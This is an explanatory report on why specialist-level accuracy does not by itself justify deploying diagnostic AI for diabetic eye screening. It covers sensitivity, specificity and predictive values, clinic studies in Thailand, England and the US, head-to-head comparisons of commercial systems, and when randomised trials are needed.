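# Why specialist-level accuracy does not settle the deployment of diagnostic AI

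## What separates an accurate diagnostic AI from a useful one?

Diagnostic AI is software that estimates whether a person has a disease from medical data, such as a photograph, a scan or a description of symptoms. Most current systems learned to do this from large collections of examples that experts had labelled. Researchers usually judge a system by its accuracy, meaning how often its output agrees with a trusted diagnosis. A health service deciding whether to deploy a system also needs to know whether using it leaves patients better off.

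AI that reads photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, can be accurate without having been shown to be useful. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (Hanhart, Celi and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that read these photographs with specialist-level accuracy and with no doctor checking the result on the spot. In 2024 the UK National Screening Committee, which advises ministers on screening, received a proposal to use such software in England's eye screening programme for people with diabetes, in place of the trained person who reads each photograph first. The committee's *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026) compared the published evidence with the committee's standing criteria. Some systems met the criteria for accuracy, but the evidence fell short on effectiveness and value for money, and the reviewers found no study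 that had measured whether fewer people lost their sight.

When the UK National Screening Committee opened a public consultation in May 2026, it still did not recommend automated grading (*UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence*, 2026). But its reviewers thought the better systems were ready to be tested in NHS services. Scotland and Portugal already use software for the first reading, which shows that a programme can run this way.

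### Diabetic retinopathy

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by high blood sugar. In the first stage, tiny bulges form in the vessel walls and may leak a little blood, usually without affecting eyesight. Wider damage and heavier bleeding follow. In the last stage, blocked vessels reduce the retina's blood supply, and the eye grows fragile new vessels as a result. These bleed and scar, and can pull the retina loose. Fluid may also collect at the macula, the central part of the retina, and blur central vision. Doctors call this maculopathy.

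Much of this happens before the person notices anything, so screening includes people who feel well. A screening photograph can show the bulges, the bleeding and the fatty deposits left by leaking vessels. Laser treatment or drug injections into the eye can then slow or halt the damage, but neither reliably restores lost sight, so timing matters. According to the UK National Screening Committee, about a third of people with diabetes had some retinopathy in 2017, and 12.3% had sight-threatening disease.

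### Measures of accuracy

Every accuracy figure depends on a reference standard, the judgement or test that researchers treat as the truth. For retinopathy, this is usually the judgement of expert graders. A high score therefore means the software agrees with experts about what a photograph shows, but it does not directly measure how well the software identifies the people who will go blind.

The choice of standard can also bias a comparison. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (2025) found high sensitivity for the more serious grades of disease in an English screening service, using the service's own final grade as the truth. In England, a second grader checks only about one in ten of the photographs that the first grader has passed as clear. For the rest, the first grader's opinion was treated as the truth, so software that spotted something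 the grader had missed would have been marked wrong. The reviewers for the UK National Screening Committee judged the comparison biased in favour of the human for this reason.

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears. The software typically produces a score, and somebody has to choose the cut-off above which it counts as a flag. Lowering the cut-off catches more disease but also flags more healthy people, so sensitivity rises as specificity falls. One product in the committee's review, RetinaLyze, matched human graders on both measures at one cut-off. At a lower cut-off, it still matched them on sensitivity but had worse specificity.

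Researchers often summarise performance over all possible cut-offs with the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots sensitivity against the share of healthy people wrongly flagged. The area under the curve is 1 for a perfect test and 0.5 for a coin toss. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen person with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports an area of 0.980 on a laboratory dataset for IDx-DR, a system that detects retinopathy without a human reading the image. That is close to perfect, but a clinic runs the software at a single cut-off, and the area does not show how many people that cut-off will miss or wrongly flag.

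A patient who has just had a result wants to know something different again: given a flag, how likely is the disease? The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have it. The negative predictive value is the share of cleared people who are free of it. Both depend on prevalence, the share of the tested population with the disease, as well as on the test:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

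Abràmoff and colleagues measured IDx-DR's sensitivity at 87.2% and its specificity at 90.7% in US primary care clinics. The table applies these rates to two hypothetical groups of 1,000 people.

| | 20% have the disease | 5% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 200 | 50 |
| Correctly flagged | 174 | 44 |
| Missed | 26 | 6 |
| People without the disease | 800 | 950 |
| Wrongly flagged | 74 | 88 |
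| Correctly cleared | 726 | 862 |
| Positive predictive value | 70% | 33% |
| Negative predictive value | 97% | 99% |

The software is equally accurate in both columns. In the first group, it flags 248 people, and about seven in ten of them have the disease. In the second, it flags 132 people, and only a third of them do. The share is lower because the second group has far fewer sick people to detect and more healthy people to flag by mistake.

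Hanhart and colleagues give positive predictive values of 12 to 51% at prevalences of 10 to 15%, which they call typical for screening. Using the figures in the table, the predictive value would be 51% at a prevalence of 10% and 62% at 15%. A system with the same sensitivity would have to flag about seven in ten healthy people for the value to fall to 12% at a prevalence of 10%, so the 12% figure probably reflects populations in which the disease is rarer, or much less specific software.

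The harm from a diagnostic error depends on what happens next. In the scheme that the UK committee considered, a human grader would check every photograph the software flagged and could overturn a false alarm, which takes some staff time. In a clinic that refers people straight from the software's output, the same error sends a healthy person to an eye specialist. Retinopathy tends to progress slowly, so a missed case may be found in the next photograph, provided that the person comes back and the disease was not already advanced.

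### Six levels of efficacy

Radiologists faced this problem long before AI, when hospitals bought expensive new scanners and nobody could show what the images did for patients. *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging* (Fryback and Thornbury, 1991) sorted the possible evidence about an imaging test into six levels. The retinopathy examples used here to illustrate those levels are this report's own.

1. Technical quality. The camera has to produce a photograph that a grader or a program can read. Hanhart and colleagues report that 12 to 43% of images were ungradable with cameras that work without pupil-widening drops, against 3.4% when staff used drops.
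2. Diagnostic accuracy. The reading separates people with referable retinopathy, meaning disease severe enough to call for a specialist examination, from everybody else.
3. Effect on diagnostic thinking. A family doctor who had assumed that a patient's eyes were healthy sees the result and now thinks retinopathy likely.
4. Effect on treatment. The doctor refers the patient, and the eye clinic offers laser treatment or brings the next check forward from a year to three months.
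5. Patient outcome. The patient keeps sight that he or she would otherwise have lost.
6. Value to society. The sight saved and the staff time freed are worth what the cameras, software, appointments and treatment cost.

Fryback and Thornbury's central claim is that success at each lower level is "logically necessary, but not sufficient" for success higher up. Diagnosing eye disease from photographs shows why it is not sufficient. A sharp photograph can still be misread. A correct reading does not change the doctor's mind if an eye clinic diagnosed the patient last year, or if the doctor distrusts the software. A doctor who accepts the reading may have no clinic to refer the patient to. A patient who is treated may have come too late to benefit, or may have had mild disease that would never have threatened sight. And a programme that saves some sight may cost so much that the money would have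 done more good elsewhere in the health service.

The first half of the claim, that the lower levels are necessary, describes how a test produces its benefit. It does not fix the order in which researchers must work. Many later writers turned the levels into phases to complete one after another, like those of drug development, but Fryback and Thornbury did not propose that. A trial can go straight to patient outcomes, and if patients do better because of the test result, the test must have performed well enough at the lower levels. Evidence from the middle levels is useful when a trial finds no benefit and researchers need to work out at which level the test failed.

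A new test can be useful without being more accurate than the old one, but its results must be accurate enough to act on. Software that reads photographs no better than a human grader could still help patients by giving them results during their visit, or by working in places that have no graders.

Evidence is scarcer on the wider effects and cost-effectiveness of diagnostic AI than on its accuracy. A review for the UK National Screening Committee, which concentrated on work published since 2020, included 72 articles on accuracy, 11 on wider effects and no UK study of cost-effectiveness. Part of the difficulty is practical and decades old. In 1972 and 1973, researchers at the University of Michigan asked doctors to write down their diagnosis before and after seeing a kidney X-ray. The researchers also wanted to compare treatment plans from before and after the X-ray, but the doctors balked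 at planning treatment before it had been taken.

### Outcomes and clinical utility

A patient outcome is something a patient experiences, such as sight loss, illness, disability or death. According to *Diabetic eye screening*, the guidance for local services in England, the screening programme exists to reduce the risk of sight loss, so changes to it should be judged by their effect on patients' sight.

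Sight loss from retinopathy takes years to develop, so researchers often measure a surrogate outcome, an earlier result that stands in for the patient outcome, such as attendance at a specialist appointment. *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, 2026) reports that people who had AI-supported screening were almost twice as likely to attend follow-up. A surrogate is informative to the extent that the remaining steps in care work. Extra attendance protects sight if the people who attend have treatable disease and then get the treatment.

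A diagnostic test has clinical utility if using it in care leaves patients better off than not using it. That depends on the alternative, so software with the same accuracy can help patients more in one place than in another. England already screens people with diabetes for sight-threatening eye disease and misses few cases. The main reasons to use software there are lower costs and less work for graders, and patients will probably notice no change at best. Where nobody photographs the eyes of people with diabetes, the same software could prevent a good deal of blindness if treatment is within reach.

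A randomised trial is the most direct way to measure clinical utility. It assigns people or clinics by chance to care with or without the test. This tends to make the groups alike in everything else, including things nobody recorded, so a later difference between them probably comes from the test. UK policy asks for evidence from such trials that a screening programme reduces illness or death. The UK National Screening Committee's reviewers found no relevant trial of AI grading from the UK or a similar country, and relied instead on four studies that compared services before and after the software was introduced. Two had no comparison group over the same period, and three did not properly adjust for other differences, so a new clinic manager or a reminder campaign could have produced the same change.

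The reviewers also noted that a trial measuring how many people lose their sight might be too small to detect any difference, because the existing programme misses so few serious cases. They allowed that comparisons of accuracy "might be a reasonable compromise" here.

### The care pathway

Between a photograph and a person's eyesight lies a care pathway, the sequence of steps from invitation or symptom to follow-up. The English programme runs roughly like this:

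- Invitation: the programme invites people with diabetes aged 12 and over, every one or two years.
- Photograph: the person attends, and staff widen the pupils with drops and take two pictures of each eye.
- Reading: up to three human graders examine the pictures.
- Result: people with no disease or mild disease wait for their next invitation, some with more serious changes go to a surveillance clinic every three to six months, and those at highest risk go to hospital.
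- Treatment: a hospital specialist examines the eye and treats it if necessary.
- Follow-up: the patient returns for checks and further treatment.

The software the committee considered would replace one person in the third of these steps. Losses at other steps can outweigh anything it gains. In 2020/21, a year disrupted by the pandemic, 67.9% of the people invited by the English programme attended screening. Suppose 100 people with referable retinopathy attend at that rate, and IDx-DR alone decides whom to flag. About 68 would be photographed and 59 flagged. Perfect software would flag all 68. With the software unchanged, persuading 80 of the 100 to attend would bring the number flagged to 70. Anyone flagged who then misses the hospital appointment has to be subtracted from these totals.

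## How well does AI match specialists at reading images, in studies and in clinics?

Researchers have studied reading the photograph more than any other step in the care pathway. In several large studies, software detected referable retinopathy at least as well as human graders. Results from clinics and independent comparisons have varied more. Some systems stayed accurate with new patients, but others missed many of the milder cases, flagged more than half of the people with healthy eyes, or could not read a large share of the photographs.

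### How a comparison with specialists works

Most studies that compare AI with specialists follow the same design. Researchers gather images that the software did not learn from, and a panel of experts decides the correct reading of each one. The researchers choose a cut-off for the software, then run it on the images and ask other clinicians to read the same ones. They count how often the software and the clinicians each agree with the panel.

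*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) used this design to test Google's software on retinal photographs from 7,517 people in Thailand's national screening programme. The software was a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting millions of internal numbers. It gave each photograph a score between 0 and 1 for each grade of retinopathy, and fixed cut-offs turned the scores into a single grade.

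The human readers were 13 people who graded photographs for the programme, one in each health region. Seven were ophthalmologists (eye doctors), five were nurses and one was a technician. An earlier version of the paper, *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2018), describes how the panel worked. Two retinal specialists graded a photograph separately, then took turns revising their grades after seeing each other's. If they still disagreed after three rounds, a senior specialist decided.

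To save time, the panel looked mainly at photographs where the software and the human grader disagreed, plus about 5% of those where they agreed. The researchers treated the shared answer as correct for the rest.

On this basis, the software found 97% of the photographs with referable retinopathy, and the graders found 74%. But the software would also have raised more false alarms, flagging about 40 of every 1,000 photographs without referable disease, compared with about 20 for the graders.

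These figures overstate the sensitivity of both the software and the graders. The panel never saw most of the photographs that both had passed as healthy, so disease that both had missed did not count against either. When Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues used the 5% sample to estimate the result of a full review, the software's sensitivity fell from 97% to 86% and the graders' fell to 61%. The gap between them hardly changed.

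The graders also differed greatly, finding between 41% and 91% of the referable photographs from their own regions. Software that beats the average grader may therefore add little in a region with a good grader.

Human readers in such studies often see only the image, although in practice they would know more about the patient. Graders in the English screening programme, for example, can see the patient's eye-chart results. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, the evaluation in an English screening service, tested what this information adds. The researchers counted a patient as flagged if the software flagged the photograph or the patient's eyesight was poor. The least sensitive of eight systems then found 87% of referable disease instead of 84%.

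### From stored photographs to primary care

Google had already published a prominent study of this kind in 2016. In *Development and validation of a deep learning algorithm for detection of diabetic retinopathy*, Gulshan and colleagues trained a neural network on more than 128,000 photographs that ophthalmologists had graded, then tested it on two other collections. According to *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*, its sensitivity exceeded 96% and its specificity exceeded 93% on both. Gulshan and colleagues also tried a stricter cut-off, which raised specificity to about 98% but lowered sensitivity to 90% on one collection and 87% on the other.

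The photographs in that study already existed, whereas the trial of IDx-DR tested a complete system, including the people who operated the camera. In 2017, Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people at ten US primary care clinics, all with diabetes and none previously diagnosed with retinopathy. The operators were clinic staff who had never photographed an eye and were given four hours of training. The software showed them within seconds whether a picture was good enough to read. If three attempts failed, they widened the patient's pupils with drops and tried again. About a quarter of patients needed the drops.

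The trial's reference standard was stricter than a second reading of the same photographs. Specialist photographers took wider, three-dimensional photographs of each eye, and three readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded them by majority vote. The photographers also took optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which measure retinal thickness and can show swelling that isn't visible in a flat photograph. IDx, which made the system and paid for the trial, had no access to the software or the results until the data were final.

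The trial produced the 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity used in the earlier worked example. Both estimates exceeded their preset targets of 85% and 82.5%. The sensitivity estimate is based on 198 patients with the disease, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 81.8% to 91.2%. The system flagged all 16 people with proliferative retinopathy, the last stage of the disease. Nearly all of the 25 people it missed had disease that did not yet threaten their sight.

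In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first system in any field of medicine that the agency allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image.

The IDx-DR trial did not compare the system with doctors. Abràmoff and colleagues cite older studies in which ophthalmologists examined eyes directly and found 33%, 34% and 73% of the disease defined by the same grading scale. Those studies involved other patients, so they are only indirect evidence that IDx-DR matches a specialist. The trial is better evidence that the system can work when ordinary clinic staff use it.

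### Skin lesions and mammograms

Researchers have made similar comparisons in other specialties, sometimes with a reference standard other than experts' opinions of an image. *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks* (Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues, 2017) compared a neural network with 21 dermatologists on photographs of skin lesions whose diagnoses had been confirmed by biopsy. The network did about as well as the dermatologists at telling cancers from harmless growths.

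The test was narrower than a dermatologist's job, because the dermatologists could not feel the lesion or ask how quickly it had changed. Doctors usually biopsy lesions that already look suspicious, so the test also provides little evidence of accuracy on the many ordinary moles that a person might photograph at home.

*International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney et al., 2020) tested software on stored mammograms from about 26,000 women in the UK and 3,000 in the US. The study counted a woman as having cancer if a biopsy confirmed it in the following years, so it included cancers that the original radiologist had missed. Compared with the original readings, the software's rate of missed cancers was 9.4 percentage points lower in the US and 2.7 points lower in the UK, and its rate of false alarms was 5.7 and 1.2 points lower.

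The gain was much smaller in the UK, which shows how much the result depends on the readers and the screening programme used for comparison. The study used archived X-rays, so it could not measure how radiologists would act on the software's output. Later trials have tested that in working screening programmes.

### Two studies in Thai clinics

Thailand had good reasons to want eye photographs read faster. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues report that the country had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes. Half the specialists worked in Bangkok, while most patients lived at least 100 kilometres from the provincial hospitals where ophthalmologists usually practise. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures away for reading. Results could take ten weeks, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (MIT Technology Review, 2020). Google's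 software could in principle return them in under ten minutes.

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues watched and interviewed nurses who used the software at eleven clinics. They found that the clinics often could not take photographs good enough for the software. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. MIT Technology Review reported that the software rejected more than a fifth of the images. A 2026 review in Retinal Physician, a journal for eye specialists, reports rejection rates of 8 to 39% in Thai screening.

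Under the study's original rules, any patient whose photograph the software rejected as unreadable had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Some patients had no car or found it hard to take time off work. Nurses sometimes believed that a rejected photograph showed a healthy eye and that the trip was unnecessary, and they spent time retaking or editing photographs. The software also needed an internet connection to process each image. At one clinic, where patients had been waiting since 6 a.m., a slow connection limited staff to screening ten of them in the first two hours.

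Rejecting a blurred photograph is often right, because a dark or blurred patch can hide disease. Much of the trouble came from the rule that turned every rejection into a referral. Beede (2020) writes in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that the researchers changed this rule. Eye specialists then reviewed the unreadable photographs alongside the patients' records and referred people only where they saw a need. This avoided some unnecessary journeys without changing the software. Beede also reports as a benefit that nurses could identify a positive result on the spot and refer the patient sooner.

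A second study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), measured a deep-learning system's accuracy in working clinics. The analysis included 7,651 patients seen at nine primary care sites in the Thai programme between December 2018 and March 2020. The system gave its result and referral advice during the visit, and a regional retinal specialist also read every image as a safeguard.

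A separate panel of retinal specialists set the reference standard. For vision-threatening disease, the results were as follows.

| | Software | Specialists who checked the images |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (share of all results that were correct) | 94.7% | 93.5% |
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity | 95.4% | 95.5% |

The software missed fewer people with vision-threatening disease than the specialists did, without raising more false alarms. This is stronger evidence than a test on stored photographs, because local staff photographed patients who had come in for screening. The study excluded people already diagnosed with severe retinopathy and people whose eyes staff could not photograph. Because the specialists' checks protected patients from the software's mistakes, the study did not test what would happen if a clinic relied on the software alone.

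The two studies are compatible because an accuracy figure counts only correct and incorrect answers about disease, and leaves out clinic waiting times and wasted journeys after poor photographs. In the prospective study, staff referred 31.5% of patients because of signs of retinopathy, poor eyesight or unreadable photographs. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy* (2022), a commentary on that study, lists slow internet, missing electronic records and problems with cameras and their operators among the obstacles to wider use.

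### Why accuracy falls in a new setting

Before IDx-DR was tried in clinics, an almost identical version had a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory collection of photographs. In the clinics, sensitivity was ten percentage points lower. Such a drop can have several causes, and only some of them mean that the software itself is reading images less accurately.

Abràmoff and colleagues attribute part of the drop between the laboratory and the trial to newly trained staff, whose photographs were poorer than a specialist photographer's. Another part came from a stricter test. In the laboratory, experts set the correct answer from the same flat photographs that the software read. In the trial, the reading centre's pictures covered more than twice as much of the retina, so disease outside the software's field of view counted as a miss.

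Small differences in clinic routine can matter as much as the camera. *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study* (Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues, 2021) used screening photographs of US military veterans in Seattle and Atlanta. Both sites used the same model of camera, but only Atlanta routinely widened patients' pupils. Human graders could not read the photographs from 2.5% of visits in Atlanta and 16.2% of visits in Seattle.

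Changing the camera can require a new study. The company behind IDx-DR later adapted its software to a handheld camera, which takes one picture of each eye instead of two and covers less of the retina. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a separate test of that version at eight US primary care sites.

AI can miss more disease in some groups of patients than in others. In the English evaluation, the sensitivity of a system called MONA fell from 90% in people under 30 to 76% in those aged 75 or over. Human graders also missed more disease in older patients, so poorer photographs are probably part of the cause. Older people more often have cataracts or small pupils, which make the retina harder to photograph.

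**Milder disease.** Large areas of bleeding are easier to detect than slight changes near the macula. Overall sensitivity therefore depends on how many patients have each form of the disease. In the English evaluation, the system Retmarker found:

- 79.5% of cases of mild retinopathy with maculopathy
- 96.7% of moderate-to-severe cases
- 97.7% of proliferative cases

Retmarker's overall sensitivity was 83.7% because about three-quarters of the referable cases were in the mild group. If the three groups had been the same size, the same detection rates would have given 91%. A study that recruits patients from an eye hospital can therefore report higher sensitivity than a screening service will get, even if the software detects each form of the disease equally well in both settings.

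When a disease is rarer, a smaller share of an AI system's flags are correct (its positive predictive value is lower), as in the earlier worked example. In the study of US veterans, Lee and colleagues counted both retinopathy and unreadable photographs as reasons to refer. About 30% of visits in Seattle and 15% in Atlanta involved one or the other. Depending on the system, 42 to 63% of flags were correct in Seattle and 25 to 39% in Atlanta.

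Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues left 4,595 of 29,943 photographs, about 15%, out of their accuracy calculation because the software, the human grader or both could not read them. They acknowledge that this may have made the software look more accurate. A clinic still has to deal with patients whose photographs are unreadable.

The published results of the IDx-DR trial show how unreadable photographs can affect measured accuracy. The software could not read the photographs of 33 people whom the reading centre could grade, and ten of them had referable disease. The headline sensitivity of 87% leaves these people out. If a clinic took no further action for the 33, the ten would be missed cases, and sensitivity would fall to 83%. If the clinic referred all 33, sensitivity would rise to 88%, but specificity would fall from about 90% to 86% because 23 people without referable disease would also be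 referred.

Another 40 people lacked a complete grade from the reading centre. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated that if the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

Software can also accept a photograph that it should reject. Human graders in the English evaluation judged about 5,600 screening visits unreadable. The published figures imply that EyeArt flagged about 96% of these for human attention, while MONA flagged only about 36% and passed the rest as clear. Some of those eyes may well have been healthy, but a patient whose cataract hides the retina needs a different examination, and a clear result could keep them from getting it. Graders can be wrong too. When Google's software and the Thai graders disagreed about whether a photograph was readable, the expert panel sided with the software 71% of the time.

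**Diseases the system was not built to find.** IDx-DR looks for retinopathy and maculopathy. In its trial, it did not flag six of 11 people with an enlarged hollow in the optic nerve, a possible sign of glaucoma, or 13 of 26 people with deposits or thinning of the kind found in age-related macular degeneration, another cause of sight loss. These do not count as errors, because the system gave the right answer about diabetic eye disease, but a patient may still take a clear result to mean that their eyes are healthy. The Thai comparison of software and graders excluded people whose other retinal diseases made retinopathy hard to grade, which avoided the issue.

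### Commercial systems on the same photographs

Studies differ in their patients, cameras and standards, all of which affect the result, so figures from separate studies are a poor guide to which product is better. A head-to-head comparison removes most of these differences by running every system on the same images.

The largest is the English evaluation, *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*. Researchers with no commercial interest in the products ran eight systems on about 200,000 screening visits to a London service in 2021 and 2022. The vendors could not see the human grades, and none of the software had been trained on the photographs. The sensitivities below exclude visits whose photographs human graders found unreadable.

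| System | Referable disease found | Proliferative disease found | People without retinopathy flagged | All visits sent to a human grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 99.5% | 61.4% | 73.5% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 99.4% | 26.4% | 48.5% |
| EyeCheckup | 95.8% | 97.5% | 50.6% | 64.9% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 95.8% | 13.2% | 34.1% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 98.7% | 38.9% | 49.8% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 97.1% | 8.6% | 28.3% |
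| MONA | 84.2% | 96.8% | 4.3% | 22.8% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 97.7% | 18.2% | 32.7% |

All eight systems found more than 95% of proliferative disease, which is the most urgent to treat. They differed much more on mild disease and false alarms. NEC missed very little but would have sent nearly three-quarters of visits to a human grader. MONA would have sent fewer than a quarter but missed about one in six referable cases. Few of the missed cases were urgent. Among 18,887 patients with referable disease and good eyesight, each system missed between 5 and 24 who needed an urgent referral.

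Some of this variation comes from the choice of cut-off, and six of the eight systems had a second approved setting for detecting more severe disease. But the cut-off does not explain all of it. EyeArt found more referable disease than EyeCheckup with far fewer false alarms, so it was more accurate on these photographs.

The earlier American comparison was less favourable. Lee and colleagues tested seven systems, all in clinical use somewhere or approved by a regulator, on 311,604 images from 23,724 veterans. Against the original human grades, the systems' sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86% and their specificity from 60% to 84%.

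The sensitivities were low partly because the veterans' health service refers people with any retinopathy, so the systems had to find mild disease, which made up most of the cases. Lee and colleagues then had experts regrade a sample of 735 visits. For moderate or worse disease, only three of the seven systems did as well as the service's own graders, who had missed none of it in readable photographs. One system found just 74% of proliferative disease. That figure comes from a small number of patients, but people whose disease is missed at this stage can lose their sight.

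The English results are more recent and come from a much larger group of patients with advanced disease, so they are probably the better guide to current products. The makers of EyeArt, OphtAI and Retmarker took part in both comparisons. Lee and colleagues agreed not to say which system produced which result, so nobody outside the study can tell whether those three systems have improved.

Participation in both comparisons was also voluntary. Eight of 25 invited systems took part in England, and five of 23 invited companies completed the American study. The English researchers suggest that some vendors may have declined because they feared poor results. If so, the average product performs worse than those in the table. Google and the maker of IDx-DR were invited to both studies but took part in neither. The best-known accuracy results for their systems still come from studies that the companies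 ran or paid for.

By 2026, the FDA had cleared three retinopathy systems: IDx-DR (now sold as LumineticsCore), EyeArt and AEYE-DS. New studies continue to appear, often from the makers. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) tested AEYE-DS against a reading centre in more than 1,200 patients. Several of the researchers work for the company that sells the system.

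Independent comparisons remain rare. *“Concerning trends” in AI eyecare*, from the Association of British Dispensing Opticians, describes a review of 131 studies of AI tools for eye disease. Only 8% compared tools with one another, and 22% compared them with human doctors. Just 11 of the studies used the tool in a live clinic where it could affect patients' care.

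## When is evidence of accuracy enough, and when is a trial needed?

Agencies that advise health services on new tests agree that accuracy alone does not show that a test helps patients, but not all of them conclude that every test needs its own trial, according to *Health technology assessment of diagnostic tests* (2023), a review of their guidance. Lord, Irwig and Simes argued in *When is measuring sensitivity and specificity sufficient to evaluate a diagnostic test* (2006) that the need for a trial depends on how the new test differs from the old one.

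### Same cases or extra cases

Doctors often already have trials showing that treatment helps people diagnosed with the old test. Lord, Irwig and Simes argue that those trials still apply if a new test picks out the same people. Accuracy studies are then enough if the new test is as sensitive as the old one and either safer or more specific, because people with the disease get the same treatment as before and fewer people suffer harm from the test or from unnecessary treatment.

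A more sensitive test finds people the old test would have missed. Existing treatment trials did not enrol these people, who may have a milder or different form of the disease and may gain less from treatment. Lord, Irwig and Simes concluded that doctors should wait for a randomised trial of treatment in the extra cases, unless the new test detects the same range and type of disease as the old one or treatment works about equally well across the whole range.

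Even if treatment works equally well in the extra patients, they must also be at high enough risk to make it worthwhile, as Staub, Lord and colleagues (2012) point out in *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes*. Suppose a treatment halves the risk of a bad outcome and seriously harms 2 in every 100 people who receive it. Among people whose risk is 20%, treating 100 prevents ten bad outcomes and causes two serious harms. Among people whose risk is 2%, treating 100 prevents only one bad outcome and causes the same two serious harms.

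Breast MRI, for example, reveals extra patches of cancer that conventional imaging misses, and women with these findings often have more extensive surgery. False positives lead to extra biopsies and sometimes an unnecessary mastectomy. In 2012 nobody was sure that the more extensive surgery improved outcomes, and a larger study of MRI's accuracy would not have answered that question.

### Overdiagnosis

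Some of the extra cases may not need treatment. Overdiagnosis means finding a real abnormality that would never have harmed the patient. A second test can correct a false alarm because the disease is absent, but in overdiagnosis experts confirm the disease, so the finding counts as a success in an accuracy study. Doctors usually cannot tell which patients would have come to no harm, so researchers can detect overdiagnosis only by comparing groups and finding more diagnoses in one group but no less illness later.

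Rodger, Ramsay and Fergusson (2012), in *Diagnostic randomized controlled trials*, describe a possible case of overdiagnosis. In a randomised trial, people with a suspected blood clot in the leg had either repeated ultrasound scans or a single scan and a blood test, followed by an X-ray of the veins if the scan was normal but the blood test was positive. The combined approach found 4% more clots, but the two groups fared equally well afterwards. Rodger and colleagues think the extra clots were probably small ones in the calf that did not matter. The result does not prove overdiagnosis, however, because a trial with few bad outcomes can miss a real difference.

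Rodger and colleagues also imagine a scanner that detects dangerous clots and ignores harmless ones. It would look insensitive compared with an X-ray that shows both, so researchers might abandon it even though it was better for patients. Lord, Staub and colleagues (2011), in *Target practice*, recommend judging a test by how well it finds disease that benefits from treatment.

UK eye screening shows why that definition matters. According to the UK National Screening Committee, a single grade for maculopathy covers both early changes that don't need treatment and swelling that does need it. Software that puts more people in this grade may be finding more treatable disease, or may only be adding people to the monitoring list. Monitoring is less harmful than needless cancer surgery, but it still takes up appointments.

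### Three uses of AI in eye screening

Accuracy evidence comes closest to being enough when software replaces a human grader in an existing programme. If the software flags the same people as the grader, they go to the same clinics and get the same treatment. *Generating evidence to support the role of AI in diabetic eye screening* (Macdonald, Zhelev and colleagues, 2025) describes the UK committee's approach, in which researchers may combine accuracy figures with existing data on how each grade of retinopathy progresses to estimate the effect on sight without measuring it directly. Macdonald and colleagues consider this method, called linked evidence, reasonable for retinopathy because data on progression are plentiful.

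Software and a grader that each find 90% of referable disease may miss different patients, and missing advanced disease does more harm than missing a borderline case. Macdonald and colleagues therefore want studies to report errors for each grade of disease.

In the committee's 2026 review, the better systems, EyeArt, EyeCheckup and NEC, matched human graders' sensitivity for referable disease but were less specific, wrongly flagging more people. A human second grader could overturn these false alarms, but a grader who knows that the software flagged a photograph may be more inclined to see disease in it, an effect called anchoring. A test of the software alone cannot measure this effect. That requires a study in working clinics, which can report results long before any patient would have lost their sight.

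The false alarms also affect the economic case. Macdonald and colleagues describe a 2016 analysis by Tufail and colleagues in which two earlier systems cost less than human grading but gave fewer patients the correct screening result, mainly because of false alarms.

Software may find more disease than graders do, as Google's did in the Thai comparison. Existing treatment evidence would apply to the extra cases if busy graders had overlooked the same grades of disease that they usually find, but it might not if most of the extra cases are borderline. Researchers can check by comparing the grades of the extra cases with those of the cases graders already find.

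This is harder in breast screening, where doctors often cannot tell which small cancers would have become dangerous. A UK trial called EDITH will begin recruiting patients to test AI reading of mammograms, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Real potential but not a quick fix*.

Where nobody was screened before, nearly every patient the software identifies would otherwise have been diagnosed later or not at all. Treatment trials are still informative if they enrolled people with disease as severe as theirs. The main uncertainty is whether the people the software flags will reach a clinic and get treatment there.

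### From a test result to a benefit

The number of people who benefit from screening is a product of several factors:

people who benefit = people screened × prevalence × sensitivity × referral uptake × share treated × treatment effect

Referral uptake is the proportion of referred people who attend the specialist appointment. The share treated is the proportion of attendees who receive treatment, and the treatment effect is the proportion of treated people who keep sight they would otherwise have lost.

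The table shows how many of 1,000 screened people with referable retinopathy would reach a specialist under three sets of assumptions. The uptake figures come from a randomised trial in Rwanda, and the sensitivities are assumed.

| Sensitivity | Referral uptake | People flagged | People who reach a specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 39.6% | 900 | 356 |
| 99% | 39.6% | 990 | 392 |
| 90% | 51.5% | 900 | 464 |

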